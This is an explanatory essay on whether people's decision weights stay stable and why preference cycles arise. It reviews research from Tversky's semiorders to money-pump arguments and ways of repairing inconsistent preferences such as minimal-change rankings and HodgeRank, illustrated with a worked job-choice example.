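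A model's error rate can be high even when a person's weights are stable. If someone departs from his usual answer a fifth of the time, even a model with exactly the right weights will miss a fifth of his answers. Errors that grow over time are better evidence that the weights have changed, because constant noise would keep the error rate the same. The researchers therefore trained a network on one session and tested it on the later ones. In the group that was unsteady in both respects, the increase in errors was significant after training on the first, third or fourth session, but fell just short of significance after training on the second. The increase was generally smaller in the other groups.

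These people's weights may have drifted, or the people may have tired of the task and answered more carelessly in later sessions. One could tell the difference by training a network on the third session and testing it on the first and the fifth. The network should do about equally badly on both if the weights drifted steadily, but worse on the fifth if people became careless.

The participants were also lay people deciding about imaginary patients. A transplant doctor may have settled rules and waver less, and so may someone choosing a job she will actually do. But the sessions spanned days, and people's weights have more time to change over years. Only 404 of the 1,410 participants gave enough valid answers, and people who stay for three sessions are probably more conscientious than those who don't.

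### Practice makes people more consistent

The weights people give to different causes may be unsteady because they have never had to make the trade-off before. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) compare two people buying a pushchair. A first-time parent doesn't know whether a heavy one is better because it is stable or worse because it is hard to steer. A parent who has owned a heavy one knows she wants a light one and how much that matters to her.

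In their first experiment, 84 students were paid to listen to unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and payment. Some students began with hard choices, such as a louder noise for more money, and others with easy ones, in which one noise was just as unpleasant as the other but paid less. All of them then chose between noises in 45 new pairs and finally rated the noises. The researchers counted a violation whenever a student chose a noise and later rated it lower than the alternative. They conclude that hard choices stabilise preferences, but the total number of violations did not differ significantly between these two groups. The groups differed more clearly in confidence, as the students who had started with easy choices were surer of their later preferences.

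In another experiment, 39 students chose between three microwave ovens twelve times. After each choice they said how important price, power and capacity were, and gave a range around each answer. The ranges narrowed over the twelve choices, which means the students became surer of their weights. Hoeffler and Ariely call this an increase in preference stability, but the weights themselves could still have changed from one choice to the next.

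In this experiment, the share of choices that contradicted the students' final ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Picking one of three ovens at random would usually contradict the ratings about two-thirds of the time, so the students started close to chance and improved somewhat. But they gave the ratings at the end, so if their weights had been drifting throughout, their later choices would have matched the ratings better just because they were made closer in time.

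An analyst can still use the finding about confidence. A client who has only compared good jobs with obviously worse ones may feel certain of her weights because she hasn't tested them on harder choices. Before recording any weights, the analyst should give her some hard trade-offs for practice, then repeat the first ones to see whether her answers stay the same.

### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

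A person can also be consistent about weights that she picked up by accident. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments on how people value familiar products and simple experiences. Arbitrary numbers, in some cases taken from a person's social security number, strongly influenced the first values people gave. Their later values were consistent with the first ones, so that better products or larger quantities got higher values. Someone who saw only the answers might think they came from stable preferences.

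Suppose the analyst starts the trade-off interview by asking, "Would you take the job with more free time for $44,000?" The job-seeker says no and settles on $46,000, which makes the full swing in free time worth $14,000. If the analyst had started at $50,000, the job-seeker might have settled on $48,000, which makes the swing worth $12,000. When the analyst asks about half the swing, the job-seeker gives half the amount in either case, $7,000 or $6,000. Her answers pass the consistency check both times, but job B wins in the first interview and job A in the second.

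Consistency checks catch careless answers, but they can't show that the analyst didn't influence a weight. Repeating the interview may not help either, if the client remembers her first answer and builds on it. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes a first decision as an imprint, after which preferences stay largely fixed. The analyst would do better to ask about the same trade-off twice, starting once from a high number and once from a low one, preferably on different days, and treat the gap between the answers as the uncertainty in the weight.

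According to Ariely and colleagues, experience with a product doesn't reduce the effect. This is compatible with what happened to the students choosing microwaves, because practice can make people apply their weights more consistently without making the weights less arbitrary.

The starting point may even affect whether an attribute counts as good or bad. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three later studies that found cases in which people had no prior sense of whether an experience was pleasant or unpleasant, even after trying a sample. Dawes thought people were good at knowing which direction is better on each attribute. They surely are for pay, but the job-seeker may not know whether working abroad is good or bad for her until she has done it for a while.

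### Asking again after two years

Environmental economists have repeated their surveys over longer periods. They often fit weights to people's choices between policies with different features and costs. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight of cost gives the amount people are willing to pay for that feature. In *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests*, Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016) gave the same people the same choices three times over two years, and also asked them directly what they would pay. The amounts people stated stayed stable, but the amounts derived from their choices changed significantly.

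The analyst would hope for the opposite, since the derived amounts depend on the weights. But the result doesn't necessarily mean that people's values changed, because a ratio of two weights can move a lot when the weight of cost moves a little. If the weights of a cleaner beach and of cost are 0.4 and 0.2, and the weight of cost falls to 0.16, the ratio rises from 2 to 2.5. The stated amounts aren't necessarily correct just because they are stable, since a bias that affects people in the same way each time is stable too.

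The result is not unusual. *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management*, which reports a choice experiment run at three points in time, notes that studies with two surveys generally find significant differences in the structure of people's preferences. It also suggests that the situation in which people answer can have a large effect. An analyst who uses old weights for a new decision should therefore check at least those that could change it.

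### Telling a change of mind from noise

When a client's answers change, the analyst needs to know why. If the change is noise, the analyst should average the answers. But if the client has changed her mind, the old answers are out of date, and averaging them with the new ones would give weights the client never held.

Hoeffler and Ariely illustrate the difference with beer. An inexperienced drinker who isn't sure how much bitterness matters to him will choose inconsistently until he works it out. But many people start with light, sweet beers and come to prefer bitter ones, so the best trade-off for them has changed.

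The kidney data could help to separate the two, because each repeated pair appeared twice in the same session. Suppose a person chooses patient A with probability p₁ in one session and p₂ in another, and that his answers are otherwise independent. Two answers in the first session differ with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), and two in the second with probability 2p₂(1 − p₂). One answer from each session differs with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Subtracting the average of the first two probabilities from the third leaves

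(p₁ − p₂)².

If he chooses A 60% of the time in both sessions, two of his answers will differ 48% of the time, whether or not they come from the same session. If he chooses A 90% of the time in one session and 30% in the other, two answers will differ 30% of the time on average within a session and 66% of the time between sessions. The extra 36 points come from the change between sessions, and the other 30 are noise.

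Keswani and colleagues don't make this comparison in the paper or its appendix. Their measure of response stability combines all of a person's answers to a pair, whether given twenty minutes or a week apart. The data are public, so someone else could make the comparison, but they would have to account for people who recognised a pair and repeated their earlier answer. Those people would look more stable within a session than they really are.

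Even a clear difference between the first two sessions could come from a passing mood rather than a change of mind. If it did, the third session should look like the first again, but if the person changed their mind, the difference should still be there.

A real change in weight should also show up in other choices. If the job-seeker now gives free time a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.3, she should switch from A to B, and in other close comparisons she should move towards whichever job offers more free time. If she moves towards free time in some and away from it in others, she is probably just wavering. The test uses only new comparisons, so she can't pass it by remembering her earlier answers.

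But people may not endorse a change in their preferences, even if it is consistent and lasting. In both groups with steady answers, people's fitted models came to depend more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may have become tired and stopped reading the rest of the profile, which would make their earlier answers better. Both explanations could produce the same choices, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

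Since the reasons people give can be wrong, the analyst can also have the client come back rested and answer ten questions instead of sixty. If she uses the features she had ignored, she was probably tired. If she still ignores them, the analyst can show her two patients who differ greatly on one of these features and ask whether she means to give it no weight.

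## Why cycles return after the causes have been weighed

Suppose the job-seeker's weights turn out to be stable. The analyst shows her the ranking A, B, C, based on totals that contain no cycle. She agrees that A beats B and B beats C, but she would still take C over A, so her preferences still form a cycle.

### Why fixed values can't produce a cycle

Her answers can follow the totals only if v(A) − v(B), v(B) − v(C) and v(C) − v(A) are all positive. These three margins can't all be positive, because each total appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they add up to zero.

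Tversky (1969) points out in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that no model that gives each option a value of its own can produce a cycle, whether or not it adds up attributes. This rules out cycles in the multiplicative model too. If the cycle returns, the job-seeker made a mistake, something changed between comparisons, or she isn't comparing totals at all.

### Counting attributes like votes

The job-seeker originally picked whichever job won on more attributes, and she may keep doing so after seeing the weights. This amounts to a majority vote in which each attribute is a voter. The jobs rank A > B > C on pay, B > C > A on free time, and C > A > B on interest. Condorcet showed in 1785 that when three voters have these rankings, a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A.

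*A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953) proves that majority votes can produce any pattern of preferences, even if every voter has a consistent ranking. So with enough attributes, someone who chooses by counting the attributes on which each option is better could also have any pattern of preferences. *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) argues that people who judge by numerous criteria will have circular preferences, so in many economic situations utility theory can't describe their preferences even approximately. The evidence was thin at the time, and Tversky lists May's experiment among several that had found no significant violation of transitivity.

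The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved a more general result in 1951. It covers any rule that combines several rankings of three or more options into one, follows them whenever they all agree, and compares any two options only by how each ranking orders those two. Such a rule can guarantee a consistent ranking only if one of the original rankings decides everything. The job-seeker could meet this condition by choosing on pay alone. The additive model avoids the result because it also uses the sizes of the differences.

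The analyst can find out whether the job-seeker is counting by raising the salary of job A from $60,000 to $90,000 and then to $150,000. C still beats A on free time and interest, so someone who counts will keep choosing C, while someone who adds will eventually switch to A unless pay hardly matters to her.

### Ignoring small differences

Tversky describes an employer who cares much more about intelligence than about experience. But intelligence tests aren't perfectly reliable, so he ignores differences of up to three points and then goes by experience. Suppose three applicants score 121, 124 and 127 and have six, four and two years of experience. He prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because the scores in each pair differ by only three points and he goes by experience. But he prefers the third to the first, because their scores differ by six. Tversky calls this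 rule a lexicographic semiorder.

To see whether people behave this way, he constructed five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. The difference in chances between neighbouring gambles was therefore hard to see, and Tversky expected some people to choose between them by the prize. He expected the same people to notice the difference in chances between a and e.

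Tversky tried this on 18 Harvard undergraduates and invited back the eight who showed signs of the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between each pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their answers. Six of the eight had a cycle in their majority choices, and it was statistically significant for five by Tversky's test. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Another explained that he went by the prize when the gambles were close and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. When asked whether this might make his choices intransitive, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

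In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by their scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students and designed the profiles to fit the difference in intellectual ability that each student seemed to ignore. Cycles appeared in 30.7% of the triples. The best-fitting transitive model predicted 19.9%, and the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30.2%. Some students emphatically denied that their preferences could be intransitive and asked to see the record. One of them said he must have made a mistake, but he called the rule a reasonable way to choose when he heard it.

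The instructions had told the students that intellectual ability would naturally matter most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which comes close to suggesting the rule. The pattern also depends on how the options are spaced. When Tversky tried the gambles on 36 other students, 13 showed it, but only six did when the gaps between the chances of winning were larger. He wanted to know whether reliable cycles can occur at all, and his experiments provide little evidence about how often they occur elsewhere.

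### Fixed weights and no shortcuts

Counting wins and ignoring small differences both throw away information, but Tversky proved that cycles can occur even when a person uses all of it. In his additive difference model, she compares two options one attribute at a time and prefers x to y if

φ₁(u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ)) > 0.

Each uᵢ is a score on one attribute, and φᵢ determines how much an advantage of a given size counts. With three or more attributes, the model rules out cycles only if every φᵢ is a straight line, so that twice the advantage always counts twice as much. The model is then the additive model. With two attributes, the φᵢ may be curved, but they must have the same shape.

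Suppose the job-seeker gives the three attributes equal weight but underweights large differences, counting each difference as its square root. A 100-point advantage then counts as 10, and a 50-point advantage counts as about 7 instead of the proportional 5.

| Comparison | Pay | Free time | Interest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +6.32 | −10 | +8.37 | +4.69 |
| B against C | +7.75 | +7.07 | −10 | +4.82 |
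| C against A | −10 | +7.07 | +5.48 | +2.55 |

This reproduces all three of her original answers, although her scores and weights never change and she ignores nothing. Counting wins is one extreme case, in which every advantage counts the same whatever its size. The lexicographic semiorder is another, in which small advantages on the main attribute count for nothing.

*Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (Klimenko, 2015) lists multiple criteria and imperfect discrimination between similar cases as conditions that make intransitivity appear. Tversky's theorem suggests that multiple criteria only make cycles possible, since someone who adds up each option's scores can use any number of criteria without creating a cycle.

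The way the analyst presents the jobs may matter too. Tversky expected people to add up each option's attributes when they see the options one at a time, and to compare the options attribute by attribute when they see the attributes one at a time. His example is a political campaign, where either each candidate presents all his views or all the candidates debate one issue at a time. The analyst's table has a column for each attribute, which makes it easy to compare the jobs one attribute at a time and so may encourage the cycle. She could describe each job on a separate page and see whether the job-seeker's answers change.

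### Weights that depend on the pair

The cycle can also return because the weights shift. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A beats B by 4 points and B beats C by 25. A and C both offer fairly interesting work, so comparing them may lead the job-seeker to think more about what her days would be like and less about money. If her weights shift to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for this comparison, C beats A by 60 to 48. The margins around the cycle, 4, 25 and 12, then add up to 41 instead of zero, so no fixed values for A, B and C could produce them.

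According to Tversky, most explanations of cycles assume such a shift of attention from one choice to the next. Missing information might cause this shift. *Incomplete Information Consumer Choice* discusses a 1974 experiment by Slovic and MacPhillamy, in which people compared pairs of high-school students. Both students in a pair had a score in one shared subject, and each had a score in another subject that the other student lacked. The missing scores had a systematic effect on the comparisons. Suppose the advert for job A mentions only pay and interest, the advert for B only pay and free time, and the advert for C only free time and interest. If the job-seeker compares each pair on the attribute both adverts mention, she will choose A over B on pay, B over C on free time and C over A on interest.

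To tell whether the weights depend on the pair or changed during the interview, the analyst can ask about A and B again immediately after the job-seeker chooses C over A. If the new weights apply to every comparison, the totals are now 48 for A, 52 for B and 60 for C, so the job-seeker should choose B over A and C over B. If the weights depend on the pair, the job-seeker will repeat her original answers.

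A trade-off question can also reveal the shift. The full swing in free time is worth 12,000 dollars of salary to the job-seeker under her original weights, but 40,000 under the weights she uses for A and C. The analyst can ask her how much salary the swing is worth, once while they discuss A and B and again while they discuss A and C. If the answers are far apart, the analyst should not average them, because the job-seeker may never have weighed the attributes the way the average implies.

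### A cause that comes up in only one comparison

An attribute missing from the table doesn't necessarily cause a cycle. If the job-seeker always takes it into account, each job still has a fixed value for her, so her answers will be consistent even though the analyst's ranking may be wrong.

A cycle can appear if she thinks of the missing attribute only some of the time. Suppose the chance to collect her daughter from school adds 40 points to job C, but she thinks of it only when she compares C with A, the job with the least free time. C then beats A by 75 to 64, A beats B by 64 to 60, and B beats C by 60 to 35. If she adds the attribute to the table and considers it in every comparison, the totals are 64 for A, 60 for B and 75 for C, which removes the cycle and ranks the jobs C, A, B.

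If the job-seeker says "but C would let me collect my daughter" in one comparison, the analyst should ask whether collecting her matters in the others too.

### Scores that depend on the other options

The analyst can also introduce a cycle herself. Earlier, adding the badly paid job D moved B ahead of A. Decision analysts call this a rank reversal. Each set of options still has a consistent ranking, so it isn't yet a cycle.

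But suppose the analyst compares the jobs two at a time and, on each attribute, gives the better job in the pair 100 points and the worse one 0. Every advantage, however small, then counts for 100 points. With fixed weights of 0.4, 0.36 and 0.24, A beats B by 64 to 36, B beats C by 76 to 24, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The cycle has returned because rescaling for every pair turns the additive model into a weighted count of wins. To avoid this, the analyst should keep one scale for all the comparisons.

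Rank reversals have been especially controversial in the analytic hierarchy process, Thomas Saaty's method for deriving weights and scores from pairwise comparisons. In its original form, the scores on each attribute add up to 1 across the options, so every new option takes a share of that total. Belton and Gear showed in 1983 that adding a copy of an existing option can change which option comes first.

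The job scores behave the same way. If the analyst scales them to add up to 1 on each attribute and weights them by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A gets 0.395 and B gets 0.388. Then a second employer makes an offer identical to A. The copy takes a share of the points for pay and interest, where A is strong, but not of the points for free time, where A scores zero. A drops to 0.251 and B to 0.315, so B now ranks first, although the job-seeker has learned nothing new about either job.

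### A cycle among the causes

The analytic hierarchy process can also hide a cycle in the weights. Suppose the job-seeker says that pay is twice as important as free time, free time is twice as important as interest, and interest is twice as important as pay. The first two answers imply that pay is four times as important as interest, so the third contradicts them. The method records her answers in a table:

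| | Pay | Free time | Interest | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| Free time | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Interest | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3.5 |

It then looks for weights that are proportional to the sums produced by multiplying each row's entries by those weights and adding them up. Equal weights work here because all the row totals are the same. The job-seeker therefore gets the same weights as someone who considers the three attributes equally important, and the jobs get the consistent ranking A, B, C.

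The method also calculates a consistency ratio to catch such contradictions. If her answers were perfectly consistent, the multiplier would equal the number of attributes, 3, but it is 3.5. Dividing the excess by one less than the number of attributes gives 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. Dividing that by 0.58, a typical value for random answers about three attributes, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.43. The usual limit is 0.1, so the analyst should question the answers.

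But the ratio measures how large the contradictions are, not whether there is a cycle. If the job-seeker had said 1.3 times as important in each comparison, the ratio would be only about 0.06, and her answers would pass despite the cycle. The analyst should therefore check the direction of the answers as well as the ratio. The analyst can also reveal the conflict with imaginary options, as with Dietrich and List's car buyer. Here, the options would be three jobs that are each excellent on one attribute and poor on the other two.

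### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Sometimes a cycle is the best policy. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, describe a fund manager who rewards a broker for picking the portfolio that earns more than its rival. Portfolio A yields 4 million dollars with probability 2/3 and 1 million otherwise. B yields 3 million for certain. C yields 5 million with probability 1/3 and 2 million otherwise. A beats B two-thirds of the time, and B beats C two-thirds of the time. C beats A whenever it yields 5 million, and also when it yields 2 million and A yields 1 million, so it wins with probability

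1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9.

A broker who only wants to beat the rival should therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A. The mathematicians Steinhaus and Trybula described this paradox in 1959.

Most people choosing a lottery would rather win more money than beat another lottery. Butler and Pogrebna used the paradox only as a guide to designing sets of three lotteries that might produce cycles for other reasons. They gave 100 students at the University of Warwick ten of these sets, plus a conventional set for comparison. The students chose between every pair in each set, ranked all three lotteries, and later repeated both tasks. At the end, each student drew one question at random and played the lottery they had chosen for real money.

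Across the ten sets, 26.5% of the answers formed cycles, compared with 6% in the conventional set. One set produced cycles about 60% of the time:

| Lottery | Three equally likely prizes |
|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 |

The students mostly preferred Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, the opposite of what we would expect if they chose by the probability of winning. So the paradox helped to find the cycles but doesn't explain them. Butler and Pogrebna suggest people focus on the largest prize when they compare Z with the certain £10, and pay more attention to probabilities when X is also available. Of the 129 choices of Z over Y, 97 were reversed when the students ranked all three.

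The effect is also fragile. When the researchers swapped the lowest prizes of X and Z and made a few other adjustments, the number of cycles dropped from 119 out of 200 to 42. They already knew from a pilot study that the set in the table was especially likely to produce cycles.

### The dispute over how common cycles are

Many psychologists and economists doubt that cyclic preferences are common. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who regularly offers his adviser a choice of two out of three meeting places. Two-thirds of the time she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. The student worries that she is irrational, but she picks whichever place is closer to where she is teaching that day. Her ranking is consistent every day, and the cycle appears only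 when he combines her choices from different days, as in Condorcet's paradox with days in place of voters.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore propose a mixture model, in which a person's ranking may change at random from one choice to the next but never contains a cycle. The model still puts a limit on her choices. If she ranks x above y 70% of the time and y above z 60% of the time, both must be true at least 30% of the time, and she must then rank x above z. In general,

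P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

The student in Tversky's experiment who so often chose e over a had chosen a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60%. Under the model, he should have chosen a over e at least six times in 20, but he did so only three times. By Regenwetter and colleagues' test, deviations as large as his would occur by chance about a third of the time. They found a significant violation for only one of the eight students, even though Tversky had selected them because they tended to produce cycles. They also reanalysed 107 datasets that combined different people's answers, and only four violated the model significantly.

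A later experiment repeated Tversky's with 18 students who had not been selected in advance, and added two new sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 tests rejected the model significantly, about what chance would produce. Both came from the same student, though, which makes them harder to dismiss as chance. In simulations, the test rejected the model for 76.6% of randomly chosen patterns that violated it, so the test isn't especially weak.

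But passing the test doesn't prove that a person's preferences are free of cycles. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on half of all days, and the reverse on the others. Every pair splits 50–50, so the choice probabilities satisfy the inequality even though her preferences form a cycle every day. This is the main problem that Birnbaum (2011) raises in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, which favours looking at combinations of answers instead of the percentages for each pair.

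Birnbaum also questioned the assumption that a person's answers are independent. In *Testing Transitivity*, 21 of 22 participants tended to reverse more choices between sessions that were further apart, which suggests that preferences change gradually. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) objected that Birnbaum's tests of independence have an unknown false-alarm rate and that the tests' results don't replicate within the same person.

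Random changes in ranking can't easily explain Butler and Pogrebna's most extreme set. Someone who picks one of Condorcet's three rankings at random for each question will produce the cycle those rankings favour with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%, and no other mixture of consistent rankings produces it more often. In the first round, 59 of the 100 students gave answers to this set that formed a cycle, all in the same direction. But in the other nine sets the average rate was 30% or less, which random changes could in principle explain.

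Across the ten sets, students gave the same three answers in both rounds 366 times out of 1,000, and 117 of these repeated patterns (32%) were cycles. Cycles were slightly more common among the repeated patterns than overall, which is further evidence that they were not mere slips, since slips should be less common among repeated patterns. In the conventional set, only one student repeated a cycle, while 51 repeated a consistent ranking.

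Birnbaum later reanalysed these data with a "true and error" model, which allows for mistakes in reporting underlying preferences. *Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, a reply to him, accepts the model as a coherent alternative but notes that others dispute whether it is uniquely suited to testing transitivity. *Identifying non transitive preferences* says the interpretation of cyclic choices is strongly contested.

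Cycles seem less common when nobody has designed the options to produce them. In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, Wang, He and He had people choose repeatedly between potential romantic partners, then fitted four transitive models and four that allow cycles. All four transitive models explained the choices better than the other four. Overall, the evidence suggests that reliable cycles exist but depend heavily on the options, and that a cycle in an ordinary interview is more likely to be a mistake or a passing change of preference.

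The analyst can estimate how often slips would produce a cycle. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, the job-seeker chooses A over B about 60% of the time and C over A about 5%. By the same formula, she chooses B over C about 92% of the time, so she will produce her original cycle about 3% of the time. The opposite cycle is equally likely because the margins add up to zero. If she gives the same cycle in several interviews and never the opposite one, slips around fixed totals are a poor explanation.

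The analyst should also ask all three questions within a few minutes. Someone whose ranking changes from day to day, like the adviser, will then give answers that are consistent within each session, even if they differ between days. If the same cycle keeps appearing, the following signs can help find its source.

| What the analyst observes | Likely source |
|---|---|
| The cycle disappears when she repeats the questions | A slip |
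| Answers agree within a sitting but form a cycle across days | A ranking that changes over time |
| The client keeps choosing C over A however much A pays | Counting attributes |
| One attribute decides close comparisons and another decides distant ones | Ignoring small differences |
| The cycle disappears when each job is on a separate page | Comparing attribute by attribute, with large differences counting too little or too much |
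| Free time is worth 12,000 dollars in one comparison and 40,000 in another | Weights that depend on the pair |
| The client mentions something in one comparison that is not in the table | A missing cause |
| The calculated order of two jobs changes when another job is added or removed | Scores or weights that depend on the set of options |
| The client says pay matters more than free time, free time more than interest, and interest more than pay | A cycle among the causes |
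| The client prefers one lottery in a pair but reverses the order when a third is present | Attention to different prizes or probabilities in different sets |

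## What can be done with a cycle that remains

Suppose the analyst has ruled out slips, missing attributes and changing scales, and the job-seeker still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The analyst can either change these preferences until they form a ranking or help her choose without one. The best-known argument for removing the cycle is that other people could exploit it.

### The money pump

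Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) retells an example from 1955. A dean has offered a man a full professorship at 5,000 dollars a year. The man would rather have an assistant professorship at 6,000, because the salary is much higher, so he pays the dean 20 dollars to switch contracts. He likes an associate professorship at 5,500 even better, because it brings more prestige for slightly less money, and he pays another 20 to switch. But he prefers the full professorship to that, for the same reason, and pays 20 more. He now has his original contract and 60 dollars less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

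The obvious reply is that people can foresee this. Suppose the job-seeker has an offer for job A, and knows that a recruiter will let her swap A for C, then C for B, and then B for A for a 20-dollar fee. She knows that once she had B, she would pay to get A back, so swapping C for B would leave her with A and 20 dollars less. She would rather keep C, so she stops after the first swap and pays nothing.

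*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a scheme that works even on someone who plans ahead. The recruiter tells the job-seeker that he will make up to three proposals and stop as soon as she accepts one. He will first ask for 20 dollars to let her keep A. If she refuses, he will offer a free swap of A for B, and if she refuses that too, a free swap of A for C. If she refuses all three, she keeps A for free.

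She knows that she would accept C, because she prefers it to A. Refusing B would therefore leave her with C, so she would accept B. This means that refusing to pay would leave her with B, and she prefers A to B even after paying 20 dollars. So she pays to keep A, which she could have kept for free, although she knew the whole scheme in advance.

*Money Pump with Foresight* had already described a scheme that works even on a victim with foresight, in which the exploiter persists with his offers. But the argument for it depends on the assumption that she would still trust her future rationality after choosing irrationally. The newer scheme ends as soon as she pays, so it needs only the weaker assumption that she is rational, and trusts herself to be, at points she can reach by choosing rationally.

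Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, objects that a rational person would refuse the deal once she realised what was happening. This is a good answer to the dean example but not to the recruiter example, because the job-seeker knows exactly what he is doing and still pays. Baumann also argues that a person with good reasons for each of her preferences may be exploitable through no fault of her own.

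She could instead resolve to refuse all three proposals and stick to the plan. That would work, but she would have to turn down C if the recruiter offered it, even though she would prefer it to A. Gustafsson rejects such plans because he thinks the rational choice depends only on the options still available. *Money Pump with Foresight* considers this kind of resolve as an alternative to reasoning backwards, and questions whether being exploitable proves someone irrational.

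A resolute job-seeker can keep her cyclic preferences without losing money, but only by refusing to act on one of them. The money pump is therefore a good argument against acting on all three, though it doesn't show which one to change.

### Changing as few preferences as possible

If the job-seeker has to give something up, she might want to give up as little as possible. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, by the pseudonymous blogger niplav, turns this idea into a procedure. Each option is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the person prefers the first option. The procedure tries every ranking, counts how many arrows it would have to add or remove to match that ranking, and keeps the ranking that needs the fewest changes.

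Three jobs have six possible rankings. The ranking A, B, C agrees with two of the job-seeker's answers and reverses her preference for C over A. Reversing an answer takes two changes, because the procedure removes one arrow and adds the opposite one. B, C, A and C, A, B also reverse one answer each. The other three rankings reverse two answers and take four changes. The procedure therefore narrows the six rankings to the three that take two changes, but can't choose between them.

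Ties like this are common. In one of niplav's examples, a person states seven preferences among seven options, and five of those preferences form a loop. Forty-nine rankings are equally close to what the person said. niplav also applied the procedure to all possible sets of arrows among up to four options, and to random samples for five and six. The average number of equally good repairs rose from 1.9 with two options to about 40 with six, though he had thought it would probably fall as options were added.

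These averages are probably too high, since a direct count for two options gives 1.5. Many of the sets also lack some comparisons, so the averages don't measure the effect of cycles alone. If someone has made no comparisons, every ranking fits equally well, which gives 720 repairs for six options. A client who has compared every pair will usually leave fewer ties.

The procedure is also slow, since it has to try 720 rankings for six options, 3.6 million for ten and more than two quintillion for twenty. In a later and fuller version, niplav proved that finding even one smallest repair is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every large set of options. This doesn't matter to someone with three job offers, but it would to a company ranking hundreds of products.

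The method does keep a cycle from affecting preferences outside it. If the job-seeker prefers all three jobs to each of five poorly paid ones, every smallest repair still ranks the three above the five, as niplav proved. But the method can discard a preference simply because it belongs to several cycles. Suppose someone prefers D to C, C to both A and B, and both A and B to D. Reversing the preference for D over C breaks both cycles, while any other repair reverses at least two preferences. The method therefore discards the preference for D over C, even if the person is surest of it.

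The three-way tie arises because the method counts every preference equally, but the analyst also knows how strong each preference is. The job-seeker prefers A to B by 4 points, B to C by 25 and C to A by 12. Her preferences form a cycle because her weights shift when she compares C with A. A natural way to break the tie is to reverse the weakest preference, A over B, which gives the ranking B, C, A.

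### Splitting off the part that goes round

Another approach keeps the strengths of the preferences and splits them into two parts. One part comes from giving each option a score, and the other consists only of cycles.

Michael Aird, developing Justin Shovelain's ideas for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, described this with a map. In his example, Alice prefers car A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, and cares only about how heavy and how sporty a car is. Each car is a point on a map with weight on one axis and sportiness on the other. An arrow at each point shows which direction she would like to move and how strongly. If her preferences were consistent, the map would have hills, and every arrow would point uphill towards cars she values more. But Alice can follow her arrows from car to car, apparently climbing the whole way, and return to where she started.

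Mathematicians call this rotation curl. If the arrows showed flowing water, a stick floating where there is curl would spin. Aird suggested removing the curl with the Helmholtz decomposition, a theorem from physics that splits a suitable field of arrows into a part without rotation and a part without sources or sinks. The rotation-free part would give Alice a consistent set of values. Aird had not done this, and he had no precise method for drawing a full map from a few known preferences.

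With a short list of options, no map is necessary. niplav used HodgeRank, an existing algorithm that applies the same idea to comparisons between separate options. When a person has compared every pair, each option's score is

s(x) = (sum of x's margins over the other options) / n,

where n is the number of options and a defeat counts as a negative margin. Job B loses to A by 4 and beats C by 25, so its score is 21/3 = 7. Job A beats B by 4 and loses to C by 12, which gives −8/3, or about −2.7. Job C gets −13/3, or about −4.3. The ranking is B, A, C.

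The scores put B ahead of A by 9.7 points, but the job-seeker preferred A by 4, a difference of 13.7. They put B ahead of C by 11.3, and she preferred B by 25, again a difference of 13.7. Her preference between C and A also differs from the scores by 13.7. This constant difference is the circulating part. It favors A over B, B over C, and C over A by the same amount, so it can't show which job is best.

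The analyst can measure how much of her preferences the circulating part accounts for by comparing squares. The squares of the three original margins add up to 4² + 25² + 12² = 785. The circulating part contributes 3 × 13.7², or about 560, which is 71% of the total. This figure would be zero if her margins had come from fixed values. The scores account for only the remaining 29%, and they put A ahead of C by just 1.7 points.

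The calculation is fast, since doubling the number of options multiplies the work by only about eight. But it changes more of her answers than necessary. The ranking B, A, C keeps her preference for B over C and reverses the other two, so it is one of the three rankings that change the most arrows. niplav compared the two methods on several criteria and found no clear winner.

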